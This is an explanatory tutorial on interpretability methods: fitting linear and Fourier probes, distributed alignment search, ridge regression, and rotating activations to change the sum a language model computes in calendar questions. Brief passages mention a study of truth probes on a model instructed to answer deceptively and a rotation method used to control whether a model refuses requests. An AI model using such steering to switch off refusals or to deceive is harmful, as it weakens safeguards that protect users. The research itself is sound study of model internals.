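# Steering a language model by rotating activations in a probe's subspace, and testing whether its answers follow

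## Activations, probes and interventions

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and predicts what comes next. To do this it computes many long lists of numbers, called activations, which hold the information it has computed so far. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how such networks reach their outputs, try to find out what these numbers mean. One of their tools is the linear probe, a simple formula that reads one variable, such as a sum or a month, from the activations. The probe also identifies the few directions in the activations that carry the variable, and a researcher can change the activations along those directions, for example by rotating them, until the probe reads a different value. If the model then answers as though the new value were true, that is evidence that the model uses what the probe reads, though how strong the evidence is is a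 complicated question.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters, many questions such as "What is four months after March?" According to their account, the model adds 4 to March's month number, 3, to form the sum 7 partway through its computation, and later converts that sum to July. Suppose a researcher overwrites the 7 with a 6, called the *written value*, without changing the question. If the model gets its answer from that sum, it should now answer June. If it still answers July, either the edit missed the sum or the answer comes from somewhere else.

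### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-8B has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999 (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*). This makes arithmetic convenient to study, because the model can give any answer in that range in one prediction.

At each token position the model holds a vector, 4,096 numbers long in Llama-3.1-8B. The vector starts out as a lookup for the token and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier positions; the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms what is already at the position. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds to it:

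vector after the layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

This running total is the *residual stream*. An *activation* is the vector at one layer and one token position. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, that output stays available to every later layer unless something cancels it. A researcher can change the stream in the same way, by adding a vector of their own.

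After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with every token in its vocabulary and gives each a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more probable it is as the next token. The model therefore has to produce "July" from the vector at the final token of the question, and attention must have carried information from "four" and "March" there beforehand.

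### Linear probes and their subspaces

To fit a linear probe, a researcher runs the model on many inputs for which the value of the variable is known and stores the activation vector h for each. The researcher then finds a weight vector w and a constant b that bring w · h + b as close as possible to the known values across all the examples. The dot product w · h multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is proportional to how far h extends in the direction of w. The part of h that lies along w is its *projection*, (w · h / ‖w‖²) w. The rest of h is at right angles to w and has no effect on the probe's output.

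A probe may need more than one weight vector to read a variable. The space spanned by its weight vectors is called the *probe subspace*, which is a plane if there are two of them. Every activation splits into a component inside this subspace and a remainder perpendicular to it, and the probe responds only to the component inside. If the subspace is a plane, an edit within it can set the probe's output to any value while leaving 4,094 of the activation's 4,096 dimensions unchanged. This makes editing through a probe attractive but also dangerous, since nothing so far guarantees that the model uses the component in that plane.

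### Why a good reading is not enough

A high probe score shows that the activations contain information about a variable, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give several reasons for this in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the variable, or the information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. Networks do encode information they don't need. In the synthetic experiments of *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes could predict a property well above chance even when it was pure noise with respect to the task.

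An intervention based on a probe can also fail when the network stores the same information twice. In *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) imagine an image classifier in which two neurons with identical values both encode whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle. A probe can reach a perfect score using one neuron while the rest of the network uses the other. Editing the probe's neuron then changes the probe's output but not the classifier's.

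In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) instructed the model Gemma-2-9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a probe that reads truth from its activations. They broke the probe's direction down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few recurring directions. Deleting features that ranked high both in the probe and in their estimated effect on the model's answer flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only in the probe flipped it on 6 percent, and deleting random features flipped it on 1 percent. However, the probe's own output shifted far more when the probe-only features were deleted. A single probe can therefore include many directions that have little effect on the answer alongside those that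 drive it.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether one can read off, and then control, the category a word belongs to. Reading worked in all four models. The directions used for reading also gave a fair amount of control over the predicted word in two Llama models, but often gave little in Qwen3 14B.

Researchers therefore intervene by changing the activation, letting the model finish its computation, and looking at the answer. The crudest intervention deletes a direction by subtracting the activation's projection onto w. If the model then gets worse at its task, the direction probably mattered, but the absence of a decline is only weak evidence that it didn't, because a second copy of the information may have survived. Researchers can also add a fixed *steering vector* v to the activation h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. People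 use steering vectors to push a model toward a topic or a tone, often without making any claim about an exact value.

*Patching*, also called an interchange intervention, replaces an activation h from one run of the model with an activation h′ stored from a run on another input. Researchers can also patch only the component inside a subspace, which makes the new activation h + P(h′ − h), where P is the projection onto that subspace. For example, Feucht and colleagues patch the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April". If they have the right subspace, the model should answer December, two months after October.

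Patching a subspace can work where patching individual neurons fails, because a variable may lie along a direction that no single neuron matches. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees, so each neuron's value depends on both inputs. For the inputs (0, 1) the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94; for (1, 1) they hold 0.60 and 1.28. The output is "true" when the two values add up to more than 1.8. Patching the first neuron from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run, as if it stood for the first input, gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54. The network still outputs "false", though both inputs should now count as 1. If the axes are first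 rotated back by 20 degrees, patching along the new first axis correctly changes the output to "true".

### Numbers on circles

Language models store numbers partly along a line, with larger numbers further out, and partly on circles. Steering by rotation acts on the circles.

A number n can be placed on a circle at the angle 2πn/T, called its *phase*. The position repeats every T steps, so T is the *period*. A point on the circle has two coordinates, cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), so reading it takes two linear probes, one for each. Such a pair in the activations is called a *Fourier feature*. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found weekdays and months arranged in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. No single direction captures such a circle, but a pair of linear probes can read it because it lies in a small linear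 subspace.

A circle seems a natural way to represent months, since December leads back to January. It is more surprising that integers get circles too, since they have no such cycle. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the model GPT-J on every integer from 0 to 360, looked for repeating patterns in the activations as the number increased, and found clear peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They added a period of 100, partly because it was strong in the data and partly because people count in base ten. They also added a straight line for overall size, and they call the resulting shape a generalized helix.

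One circle leaves a number ambiguous, or else blurred. Several together pin it down:

| Number | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0° | 72° | 216° | 21.6° |
| 7 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 25.2° |
| 17 | 180° | 144° | 252° | 61.2° |

The numbers 7 and 17 fall at the same point on each of the three short circles, so only the period-100 circle separates them. In principle, that circle alone could distinguish all the numbers under 100. But neighboring numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise is enough to turn a 7 into a 6, whereas 6 and 7 are on opposite sides of the period-2 circle.

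Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found this division of labor in GPT-2-XL fine-tuned on addition. For 15 + 93, a wave of period 520 raised the scores of all numbers near 108, without singling out 108. A wave of period 2 favored even numbers. Adding the five strongest waves was enough to give 108 the highest score. Feucht and colleagues tested the same idea in Llama-3.1-8B by switching off just two neurons, both involved in telling odd from even. On the month questions, probability then moved from the right answer to neighboring answers of the wrong parity.

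Kantamneni and Tegmark used patching to test whether GPT-J uses the circles or whether they can only be read from its activations. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the right one, and measured how much the logit of the right answer rose. At the best layer, the real activation raised it by 8.34 and the nine-term helix by 7.21. An approximation using the directions along which the activations vary most raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the circles for addition. The evidence is weaker for integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, where the helix did worse than the directions of greatest variation, so numbers probably have further structure that the helix leaves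 out.

For questions about months, such as the running example, Feucht and colleagues found the intermediate sum on the same base-ten circles used for ordinary addition, rather than on the twelve-month circle one would expect. Overwriting 7 with 6 therefore means moving the activation from 252° to 216° on the circle of period 10, from 144° to 72° on the circle of period 5, and so on for each period used.

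### Earlier edits through probes, 2018 to 2023

Barez and colleagues credit Mario Giulianelli and co-workers with first steering a model through a trained probe, in 2018. Giulianelli's team moved the activations of an older kind of language model one step along the probe's gradient, the direction that most improves the probe's reading. The model then got better at matching verbs to their subjects.

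Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, replaced the single nudge with repeated updates. They chose the value they wanted the probe to read, measured the probe's error L relative to it, and updated the activation by h ← h − δ∇L, with a small step size δ, until the error stopped falling. They tested this on sentences that could be parsed in two ways. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the gap takes "were" if both are falling and "was" if only the dog is. They edited the activations of BERT, a model trained to fill such gaps, toward one parse or the other. Its preference between the verbs shifted accordingly, at least with probes that read distances between words in the parse. Probes for a word's depth in the parse also scored well, but edits made through them had no consistent effect. In a version of BERT trained to answer questions, the probes read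 the syntax well and the edits changed their readings as planned, but the answers hardly followed. The researchers said they suspected, but could not prove, that this model did not use the syntax at all.

In the best-known early case, *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on move lists from Othello games. Players place discs on a grid and flip the opponent's discs that they trap between their own, so which moves are legal depends on the whole board. Although the model was never given the board, nonlinear probes could recover it from the activations with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent per square, while linear probes never got below 20 percent.

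Li and colleagues then used gradient steps to change a single square until the probe's output showed a different board, and compared the model's top moves with the legal moves on that new board. They had to repeat the edit at several layers in a row because later layers drew on unedited information from earlier positions and partly undid the change. The edit reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game can reach. Those unreachable boards are *off-distribution*, unlike anything the model meets in ordinary play, so a memorized list of games could hardly explain the result.

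Linear probes had done poorly because they were trained to predict the wrong variable. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained them to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white, and accuracy rose from about 75 percent to over 99. Interventions no longer needed the gradient search either. Adding the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" at each layer left 0.10 errors per case, about as good as the 0.12 from the older method. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, have since found that seven other language models trained on the game also learn the board.

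A square on the board has only three states, each with its own direction, so pushing the activation toward one of them is enough to change the state. For numbers on a circle, adding the same vector to two points generally turns them through different angles, so a fixed vector that takes 7 to 6 will take some other starting value to the wrong place.

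## Fitting a probe whose directions the model uses

To move an activation around a circle, a researcher first has to find the plane the circle lies in. They can train a probe to read the variable, compare the average activations for each value, or search for a subspace where patching changes the answer. Training a probe takes the least compute but is the easiest to get wrong, because the probe that reads a variable most accurately can be useless for steering.

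### Fitting the sine and cosine probes

Feucht and colleagues trained their probes on addition prompts of the form "a+b=", with both numbers between 1 and 199. They took the activations from the last token, the equals sign.

They chose this position after patching whole activations. When they took the last token's activation from "two days after Monday" and patched it into "five days after Thursday" at layer 15, the model answered Saturday, two days after Thursday, 81 percent of the time. So by layer 15 the last token had received the offset but not the starting day. From about layer 18, the same kind of patch made the model give the first prompt's answer, Wednesday. The model therefore seems to do the addition at the last token, around layer 18.

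For each layer and each period T from 1 to 150, they fitted two linear probes to the activation h, where n = a + b:

w_sin · h + b_sin ≈ sin(2πn/T)

w_cos · h + b_cos ≈ cos(2πn/T)

For "8+5=" and T = 10, the sum 13 has a phase of 468°, equivalent to 108°, so the sine target is 0.95 and the cosine target is −0.31. The researchers trained each probe separately by gradient descent on the mean squared error, for 500 passes through the data. When T = 2, the sine target is 0 for every whole number, so only the cosine probe has anything to learn.

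They then compared the periods by R², the share of a target's variance that the probe accounts for. Fourier features began to appear around layer 15, and R² stood out at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20. For longer periods, R² was high over a broad range with no sharp peak, which is unsurprising because waves of period 98 and 100 barely differ over a few hundred numbers. The team kept 50 and 100 because R² was high there and because these periods suit a base-ten system, so the choice rests partly on an assumption about how the model counts.

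Fitting probes on the calendar questions themselves takes more care, because a probe has 4,096 weights and there are only 98 weekday questions and 288 month questions. With fewer examples than weights, a probe can usually match every target exactly, even if the targets are random. To look for the months' own twelve-step circle, the team therefore used a method from Engels and colleagues. They reduced each activation to its top five *principal components*, its coordinates along the five perpendicular directions in which activations vary most, and fitted the probes to those five numbers. They found the twelve-step circle at the starting month's token throughout the layers. At the last token, they could not find it reliably until layers 22 to 25, well after the addition.

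### Distributed alignment search

The probes can have a high R² even if the model doesn't use the plane they identify. To check whether it does, Feucht and colleagues compared the probes with subspaces from *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced. DAS learns a subspace from how patching it changes the model's output.

It starts from a hypothesis about which variables the model computes. Take the prompts "three months after January" and "one month after July", and patch part of the first activation into the second run. The hypothesis predicts a different answer depending on what that part holds:

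| Variable in the patched subspace | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Starting month (January) | February, one month after January |
| Offset (three) | October, three months after July |
| Result (April) | April |

To find the subspace for the starting month, DAS patches a trial subspace and measures how far the model's output is from "February". The gradient of this error gives how to turn the subspace to make "February" more probable. DAS repeats this over many pairs of prompts. The projection onto the subspace is RRᵀ, where the columns of R are k perpendicular unit vectors that span it. Training changes only R, not the model's weights. The score is the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of patches on held-out pairs after which the model gives the predicted answer.

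Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs per task and tested on 512, using only questions that the model answers correctly. On the month questions, patching an eight-dimensional subspace for the starting month just before the layer-18 MLP gave the predicted answer 93 percent of the time. Just after that MLP, accuracy fell by about 80 points, but patching a subspace for the result gave the predicted answer 85 percent of the time. This is good evidence that the layer-18 MLP combines the two inputs, which suggests steering right after that MLP.

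They also used DAS to decide which periods to steer. For each probe's weight vector w, they computed ‖RRᵀw‖/‖w‖, which is 1 if w lies entirely inside the DAS subspace for the result and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. The probes overlapped substantially with these subspaces, even for tasks the probes were not trained on. Based on this overlap, they steered periods 2, 5 and 10 for weekdays, added 20 and 50 for months and hours, and used 100 only for addition, the one task with answers above 100. For months, they steered periods 20 and 50 even though they report significant overlap only for periods up to 10.

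The edit needs the probes as well as DAS because DAS finds where the sum is stored but gives no coordinates for it. DAS can copy a 6 from another prompt, but it doesn't show where in the subspace 6 lies. The probes supply that position by assigning every number an angle.

The first of DAS's two weaknesses is that a researcher's label for a subspace is only a hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues applied DAS to a version of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word, such as "taxi" and "car". One subspace passed the patching test perfectly as a representation of whether the first word implies the second, but a further search split it almost perfectly into two parts that held the identities of the two words, so the subspace stored the words rather than the relation. In a network trained to compare two pairs of objects, however,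 the subspace for "the first pair is equal" did not split this way. Patching individual neurons would have missed this subspace, since a search over groups of neurons reached an accuracy of only 64 percent for the relation, compared with 99 percent for DAS.

DAS's other weakness is that it can find effects the network does not produce by itself, because it searches for anything that changes the output. Geiger and colleagues could partly control even an untrained network once its hidden layer was far larger than its input.

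### Directions from class means

For a yes-or-no variable, a researcher can subtract the average activation of the "no" examples from that of the "yes" examples. For a variable with many values, they can average the activations at each value and take the plane in which these averages vary most. Averaging removes much of the variation among examples with the same value.

A probe's weights can point in a quite different direction from the one that encodes the variable, because the probe may use some directions only to cancel noise. Suppose one coordinate of the activation holds the variable plus some noise, and a second holds the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second from the first and reads the variable exactly, so its weights on the two coordinates are equal in size. But the class means differ only along the first coordinate. An edit along the probe's weights would move both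 coordinates by the same amount, and the change to the second would be useless at best.

This is why Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built their steering directions from means instead of their probes' weights. The probe's freedom is an advantage for reading activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that a probe trained on all the examples can separate two classes better than the line between their averages, particularly if the classes differ in more than their averages.

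### Why the best-decoding probe can fail to steer

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) worked out how a regression probe divides its weight among directions. They compared *ordinary least squares*, which minimizes only the squared error, with *ridge regression*, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights.

Shift the activations and the variable so that both have mean zero, and describe each activation by its principal components. Let z_j be the coordinate of example j along one component, f_j the value of the variable, and w the probe's weight on that component. The coordinates along different components are uncorrelated, so the cross terms in the squared error cancel and one can solve for each weight separately, by minimizing

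Σ(w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σz_j² + λ) = Σz_j f_j. Dividing both sides by the number of examples, n, gives

w = covariance / (variance + λ/n)

where the covariance is the average of z_j f_j and the variance is the average of z_j². Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0.

In a finite sample, a component with no real relation to the variable will still have some covariance with it, typically about σ_v σ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the variable. Dividing by the component's variance σ_v² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ_v√n), so the less such a component varies, the more weight it gets. A penalty prevents this by keeping the denominator from falling below λ/n.

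Here is an invented example with 10,000 examples and σ_f = 1. The loud component really is related to the variable and the quiet one isn't:

| | Loud component | Quiet component |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.001 |
| Covariance in the sample | 0.5 | 0.00001 |
| Weight without a penalty | 0.5 | 10 |
| Weight with λ = 100 | 0.495 | 0.001 |

On ordinary activations, the quiet component contributes only about 10 × 0.001 = 0.01 to the unpenalized probe's output, while the loud one contributes about 0.5. But the weight vector points almost entirely along the quiet component, and steering moves the activation along the weight vector. The smallest edit that raises the probe's output by 1 moves the activation by 0.1 along the quiet component, a hundred times its normal variation, and by only 0.005 along the loud one. If the model uses the loud component, its answer will stay the same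 even though the probe's output rises as intended. With the penalty, the edit moves the activation by about 2 along the loud component.

Too large a penalty also stops the probe from correcting for overlapping signals, because the weights become proportional to the covariances alone as λ grows. For a yes-or-no variable, the weights in this limit point along the difference between the class means, so increasing λ moves ridge regression from an ordinary probe to a class-mean direction.

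### Birth years and a hidden Markov model

Emneby and colleagues tested this first on Llama-2-7B. They gave it 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", for people born between 1900 and 1999, so that the next digit gives the decade. They fitted probes for the birth year at the last token of the name in layer 8. To test a direction, they took one person's component along it and patched it into the run for another person. The *intervention loss* is the average squared difference, in decades, between the model's expected decade after the patch and the first person's birth decade.

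The second test used a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at every step. This one had three hidden states. Predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires tracking the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Earlier researchers had trained a small transformer on this process and found that linear probes read these probabilities almost perfectly. Emneby and colleagues edited the activations through the probes and compared the transformer's predictions with the correct ones, which they could calculate exactly.

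| Test and method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year, least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Birth year, ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Birth year, DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |
| Markov, least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Markov, ridge | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Markov, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |

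In both tests, the least-squares probe predicted the variable most accurately but was the worst at steering the model. On birth years its loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe came close to DAS in both effect and direction. The 26-degree angle between their directions is small, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. This agreement is the most persuasive part of the result, because ridge regression uses information about interventions only to choose λ.

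The Markov test also shows that a common safeguard, checking a probe on new data, can miss a probe that doesn't work for steering. The check works on birth years, where the least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on its training examples to 0.38 on new ones, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. On the Markov process, the least-squares probe was about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out sequences, yet steering with it had no effect on the output. Sampling noise cannot be the cause in the main Markov experiment, which used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. Directions with very low variance had a small covariance with the variable, for reasons that Emneby and colleagues leave open, and least squares magnified it. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5 percent of the probe's squared weight.

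As λ increased, the probe loss kept rising, while the intervention loss fell and then rose again. They therefore recommend choosing λ by its effect on interventions.

On birth years, the ridge probe largely ignored the component with the most variance, which had about 6,700 times the variance of the ridge direction, so ridge regression was not simply favoring whatever varies most. Components that have no effect individually could still have one in combination. To check this, the researchers ran DAS within the space of the 100 components that least squares weighted most heavily, and found no direction that changed the answer. The check is incomplete because those components held only about 35 percent of the squared weight.

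The results have other limits. Control was partial even with DAS. A loss of 6.4 corresponds to a typical miss of 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 decades without intervention. Emneby and colleagues tested only one large language model, and their theory covers probes for continuous variables, whereas most probes in practice are classifiers. They also stress that their argument explains why least squares tends to go wrong, but doesn't guarantee that ridge regression finds the directions a model uses, or that those directions are loud.

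Sines and cosines are continuous targets, so the formula applies to Fourier probes. Feucht and colleagues minimized the squared error with no penalty. Stopping gradient descent after a fixed number of passes may have partly substituted for one, since weights on low-variance directions tend to need many passes to grow. The probes' overlap with the DAS subspace is a better reason to trust them, because a probe made up of low-variance directions the model doesn't use would be unlikely to overlap with it.

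### Variables that are easy to read and hard to steer

Even a carefully fitted probe can find a variable that the model doesn't use. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) use one set of vectors to give an example of a variable the model uses and one it doesn't. English has two ways of describing a gift, "gave her a book" and "gave a book to her", and verbs differ in how strongly they favor one over the other, which is called verb bias. The researchers showed Llama-2-13B several sentences with the same verb and structure and averaged its activations at the verb in the sentence that followed. From layer 15 on, adding the resulting steering vector to a new sentence made the model favor the structure of the earlier sentences.

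The researchers had 2,200 such vectors of 5,120 numbers each, but only 22 verbs, so an unrestricted regression could easily have fitted chance patterns in the sample. They reduced the vectors to 50 principal components before fitting, which, like a ridge penalty, keeps low-variance directions out of the probe. Normally, the more a verb favored the "to" form, the further its vector pushed new sentences toward that form. The model evidently uses the probe's direction, because editing each verb's bias b to 1 − b reversed this relationship, and giving all verbs the same bias removed the differences between them.

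They then fitted a second variable, an error signal that measures how far the structure in the earlier sentences departed from the verb's usual preference. People are more likely to reuse a structure when it is surprising for the verb, and so are language models when the earlier sentences are in their context. In the middle layers, predictions of the error signal for verbs left out of the fitting had a correlation of up to 0.91 with the true values. If the signal played a role in ordinary steering, the unedited vectors should have had a stronger effect when the structure was surprising, but they did not. Editing the signal did nothing at layer 10 but shifted the model's preferences systematically from layer 15 on. An edit along a direction can therefore change the output even if the direction plays no such role in ordinary steering. Zhou, McCoy and Frank add that the error signal largely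 reflects which structure came before, so this may explain some of the edit's effect.

Whether an answer will be correct is another variable that probes read well. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, studied a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. From the first 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe gave a higher score to an eventually correct answer than to an incorrect one about 76 percent of the time, where chance is 50. Kirin also tried to improve the answers by adding a direction to the activations, and chose it in seven ways:

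- the weights of a probe
- the same weights, rescaled to the size of the activations
- the gradient of a probe's score
- the difference between the mean activations of successful and failed answers
- three small trained add-on networks: one derived from a classifier, one trained to make the correct answer more probable, and one rewarded for success

None of them raised the success rate consistently. The rewarded network's reward increased during training, but on 12 new tasks its success rate was 47.9 percent, compared with 45.8 percent for a random direction and 43.8 percent without steering. These tests could have missed a moderate effect because the edits were weak and the tests were small, several with only six tasks.

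In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a tiny model they trained to reach a target number by combining six others. They compared probe weights, differences of means, and vectors optimized directly to make correct answers more likely. Probes predicted success very well by the end of an attempt, but no direction consistently improved the model's reasoning.

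Correctness may be harder to steer than a sum because changing "wrong" to "correct" doesn't imply a particular new answer, as changing a 7 to a 6 implies June. The steering results of Mehrafarin and Konstas fit this explanation. They took activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and marked the ones that produced the correct answer when patched into a run with no reasoning. For each question, they subtracted half the mean of the unmarked activations from the mean of the marked ones, then rotated the no-reasoning activation to point in the resulting direction. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy over 25 tasks from 46 to 85 percent. When they used one average direction for all the questions in a task, accuracy stayed at 46 percent. They needed the correct answers to mark the activations, so each question's direction may simply contain information about its own answer, which wouldn't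 help with other questions.

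## Rotating an activation to a chosen value

A researcher who has a sine probe and a cosine probe for a number can change the encoded number by rotating the activation within the plane that the two probes span. The rotation changes the activation's angle in that plane and leaves its components outside the plane unchanged.

### Rotation in a plane

Take two vectors b₁ and b₂ that span the plane, each of length 1 and at right angles to each other. A researcher who starts with two vectors u and v at some other angle can scale u to length 1 to get b₁, subtract from v its projection onto b₁, and scale what remains to length 1 to get b₂. Let B be the matrix whose columns are b₁ and b₂. The matrix that turns an activation by an angle φ within the plane is

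R = I − BBᵀ + B R(φ) Bᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and R(φ) is the two-dimensional rotation that takes the point (x, y) to (x cos φ − y sin φ, x sin φ + y cos φ). (This R is unrelated to the matrix R in DAS.) When R multiplies an activation h, the term B R(φ) Bᵀ computes h's two coordinates in the plane, rotates them, and converts the result back into a vector of 4,096 numbers. The term I − BBᵀ keeps the part of h outside the plane. Rotation doesn't change the length of the component in the plane, so the length of the whole activation stays the same.

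The simplest case is a half-turn (φ = 180°), which changes the sign of both coordinates, so the edit becomes h − 2BBᵀh. On a circle of period 10, this adds 5 to the digit, so the researcher doesn't need to know what the digit is. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, did this on Llama 3 8B. They fitted a separate pair of probes for the units, the tens and the hundreds digit, and gave the model prompts such as "375 + 0 =". A half-turn in the plane for the tens digit should make the model answer 325. They tested this on each digit of every number from 0 to 999, editing the activation at the number's token in layer 3.

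The model gave exactly the intended number 15 percent of the time when the hundreds or units digit was edited, and 10 percent of the time when the tens digit was. A random number would be right 0.1 percent of the time, so the planes clearly affect the model's answers. About half of the answers were closer to the intended number than they would be if the edited digit were off by 1. To explain why most edits did not produce the intended number, Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also represent the number in a second form, or that some information may leave the token before layer 3.

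Turning by a fixed angle adds a fixed amount to the number. To set the number to a chosen value, the researcher needs to turn each activation by a different angle, so that all of them end up at the same target angle θ. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, who rotate activations to control whether a model refuses a request, give a shortcut that avoids working out the current angle:

h′ = h − BBᵀh + ‖Bᵀh‖ (b₁ cos θ + b₂ sin θ)

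The formula replaces the activation's component in the plane with one of the same length at angle θ. This is equivalent to measuring the current angle and rotating by its difference from θ.

### Setting the phase for several periods

Feucht and colleagues apply this idea to the sum in a calendar question, one period at a time. Suppose the written value is n′. For each period T that they want to edit, they

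1. read the current sine and cosine from the activation: ŝ = w_sin · h + b_sin and ĉ = w_cos · h + b_cos
2. compute the current radius: r = √(ŝ² + ĉ²)
3. compute the phase of the written value: θ = 2πn′/T
4. move the activation so that the readings match the new phase.

Their formula for the last step is

h ← h + (αr sin θ − ŝ) ŵ_sin + (αr cos θ − ĉ) ŵ_cos

where ŵ_sin and ŵ_cos are the probes' weight vectors scaled to length 1. Each bracket holds the reading they want minus the reading they have. The factor α stretches the radius, and α = 1 leaves it as it was.

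Setting r to the radius observed on each prompt keeps the edit in proportion to what the model produced there. The probes' training targets all lie on a circle of radius 1, so r could instead be set to 1 for every prompt, much as Engels and colleagues do when they write a new weekday. But Feucht and colleagues trained the probes on addition and apply them to months, where the readings may not have a radius of 1.

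### Changing 7 to 6

In the question "What is four months after March?", the sum is 7. Suppose the readings are exactly those of a 7, with a radius of 1. Suppose also that α = 1 and that the probes' weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.

On the circle of period 10, 7 has a phase of 252°, with a sine of −0.951 and a cosine of −0.309. The written value, 6, has a phase of 216°, with a sine of −0.588 and a cosine of −0.809. The sine has to change by +0.363 and the cosine by −0.500, so the edit for this period is

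h ← h + 0.363 w_sin − 0.500 w_cos

If the sum had been 9, the sine would already be right and the cosine would need to change by −1.618. A fixed steering vector would not work because the change needed depends on the original sum.

The same calculation for each period used on the month questions gives:

| Period | Phase of 7 | Phase of 6 | Change in sine | Change in cosine | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
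| 2 | 180° | 0° | 0 | +2.000 | 2.000 |
| 5 | 144° | 72° | +0.363 | +1.118 | 1.176 |
| 10 | 252° | 216° | +0.363 | −0.500 | 0.618 |
| 20 | 126° | 108° | +0.142 | +0.279 | 0.313 |
| 50 | 50.4° | 43.2° | −0.086 | +0.092 | 0.126 |

Changing 7 to 6 mostly changes the parity, at least as the probes measure it. The activation moves to the opposite side of the period-2 circle but barely moves on the period-50 circle. The sine probe for period 2 had nothing to learn because its target is zero for every integer, so it is safer to leave it out of the edit.

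### Values that share phases

The circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 are not enough to say "June", because 16 has the same phase as 6 on all three. Sixteen months into a count that starts with January is April. With the longer periods included, the phases are:

| Sum | Month | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 20 | Period 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | June | 0° | 72° | 216° | 108° | 43.2° |
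| 16 | April | 0° | 72° | 216° | 288° | 115.2° |
| 26 | February | 0° | 72° | 216° | 108° | 187.2° |

The circle of period 20 puts 6 and 16 on opposite sides, but 6 and 26 coincide on it and are separated only on the circle of period 50. Two numbers have the same phase on every circle if their difference is a multiple of all the periods. With periods 2, 5 and 10, the phases repeat every 10 numbers. Adding period 20 makes them repeat every 20, and also adding period 50 makes them repeat every 100. Sums in the month questions go up to 36, for "twenty-four months after December", so an edit needs the circle of period 50 to specify a sum uniquely. The circle of period 20 isn't necessary for this, but it makes 6 and 16 easier to tell apart, because they are 180° apart on it and only 72° apart on the circle of period 50.

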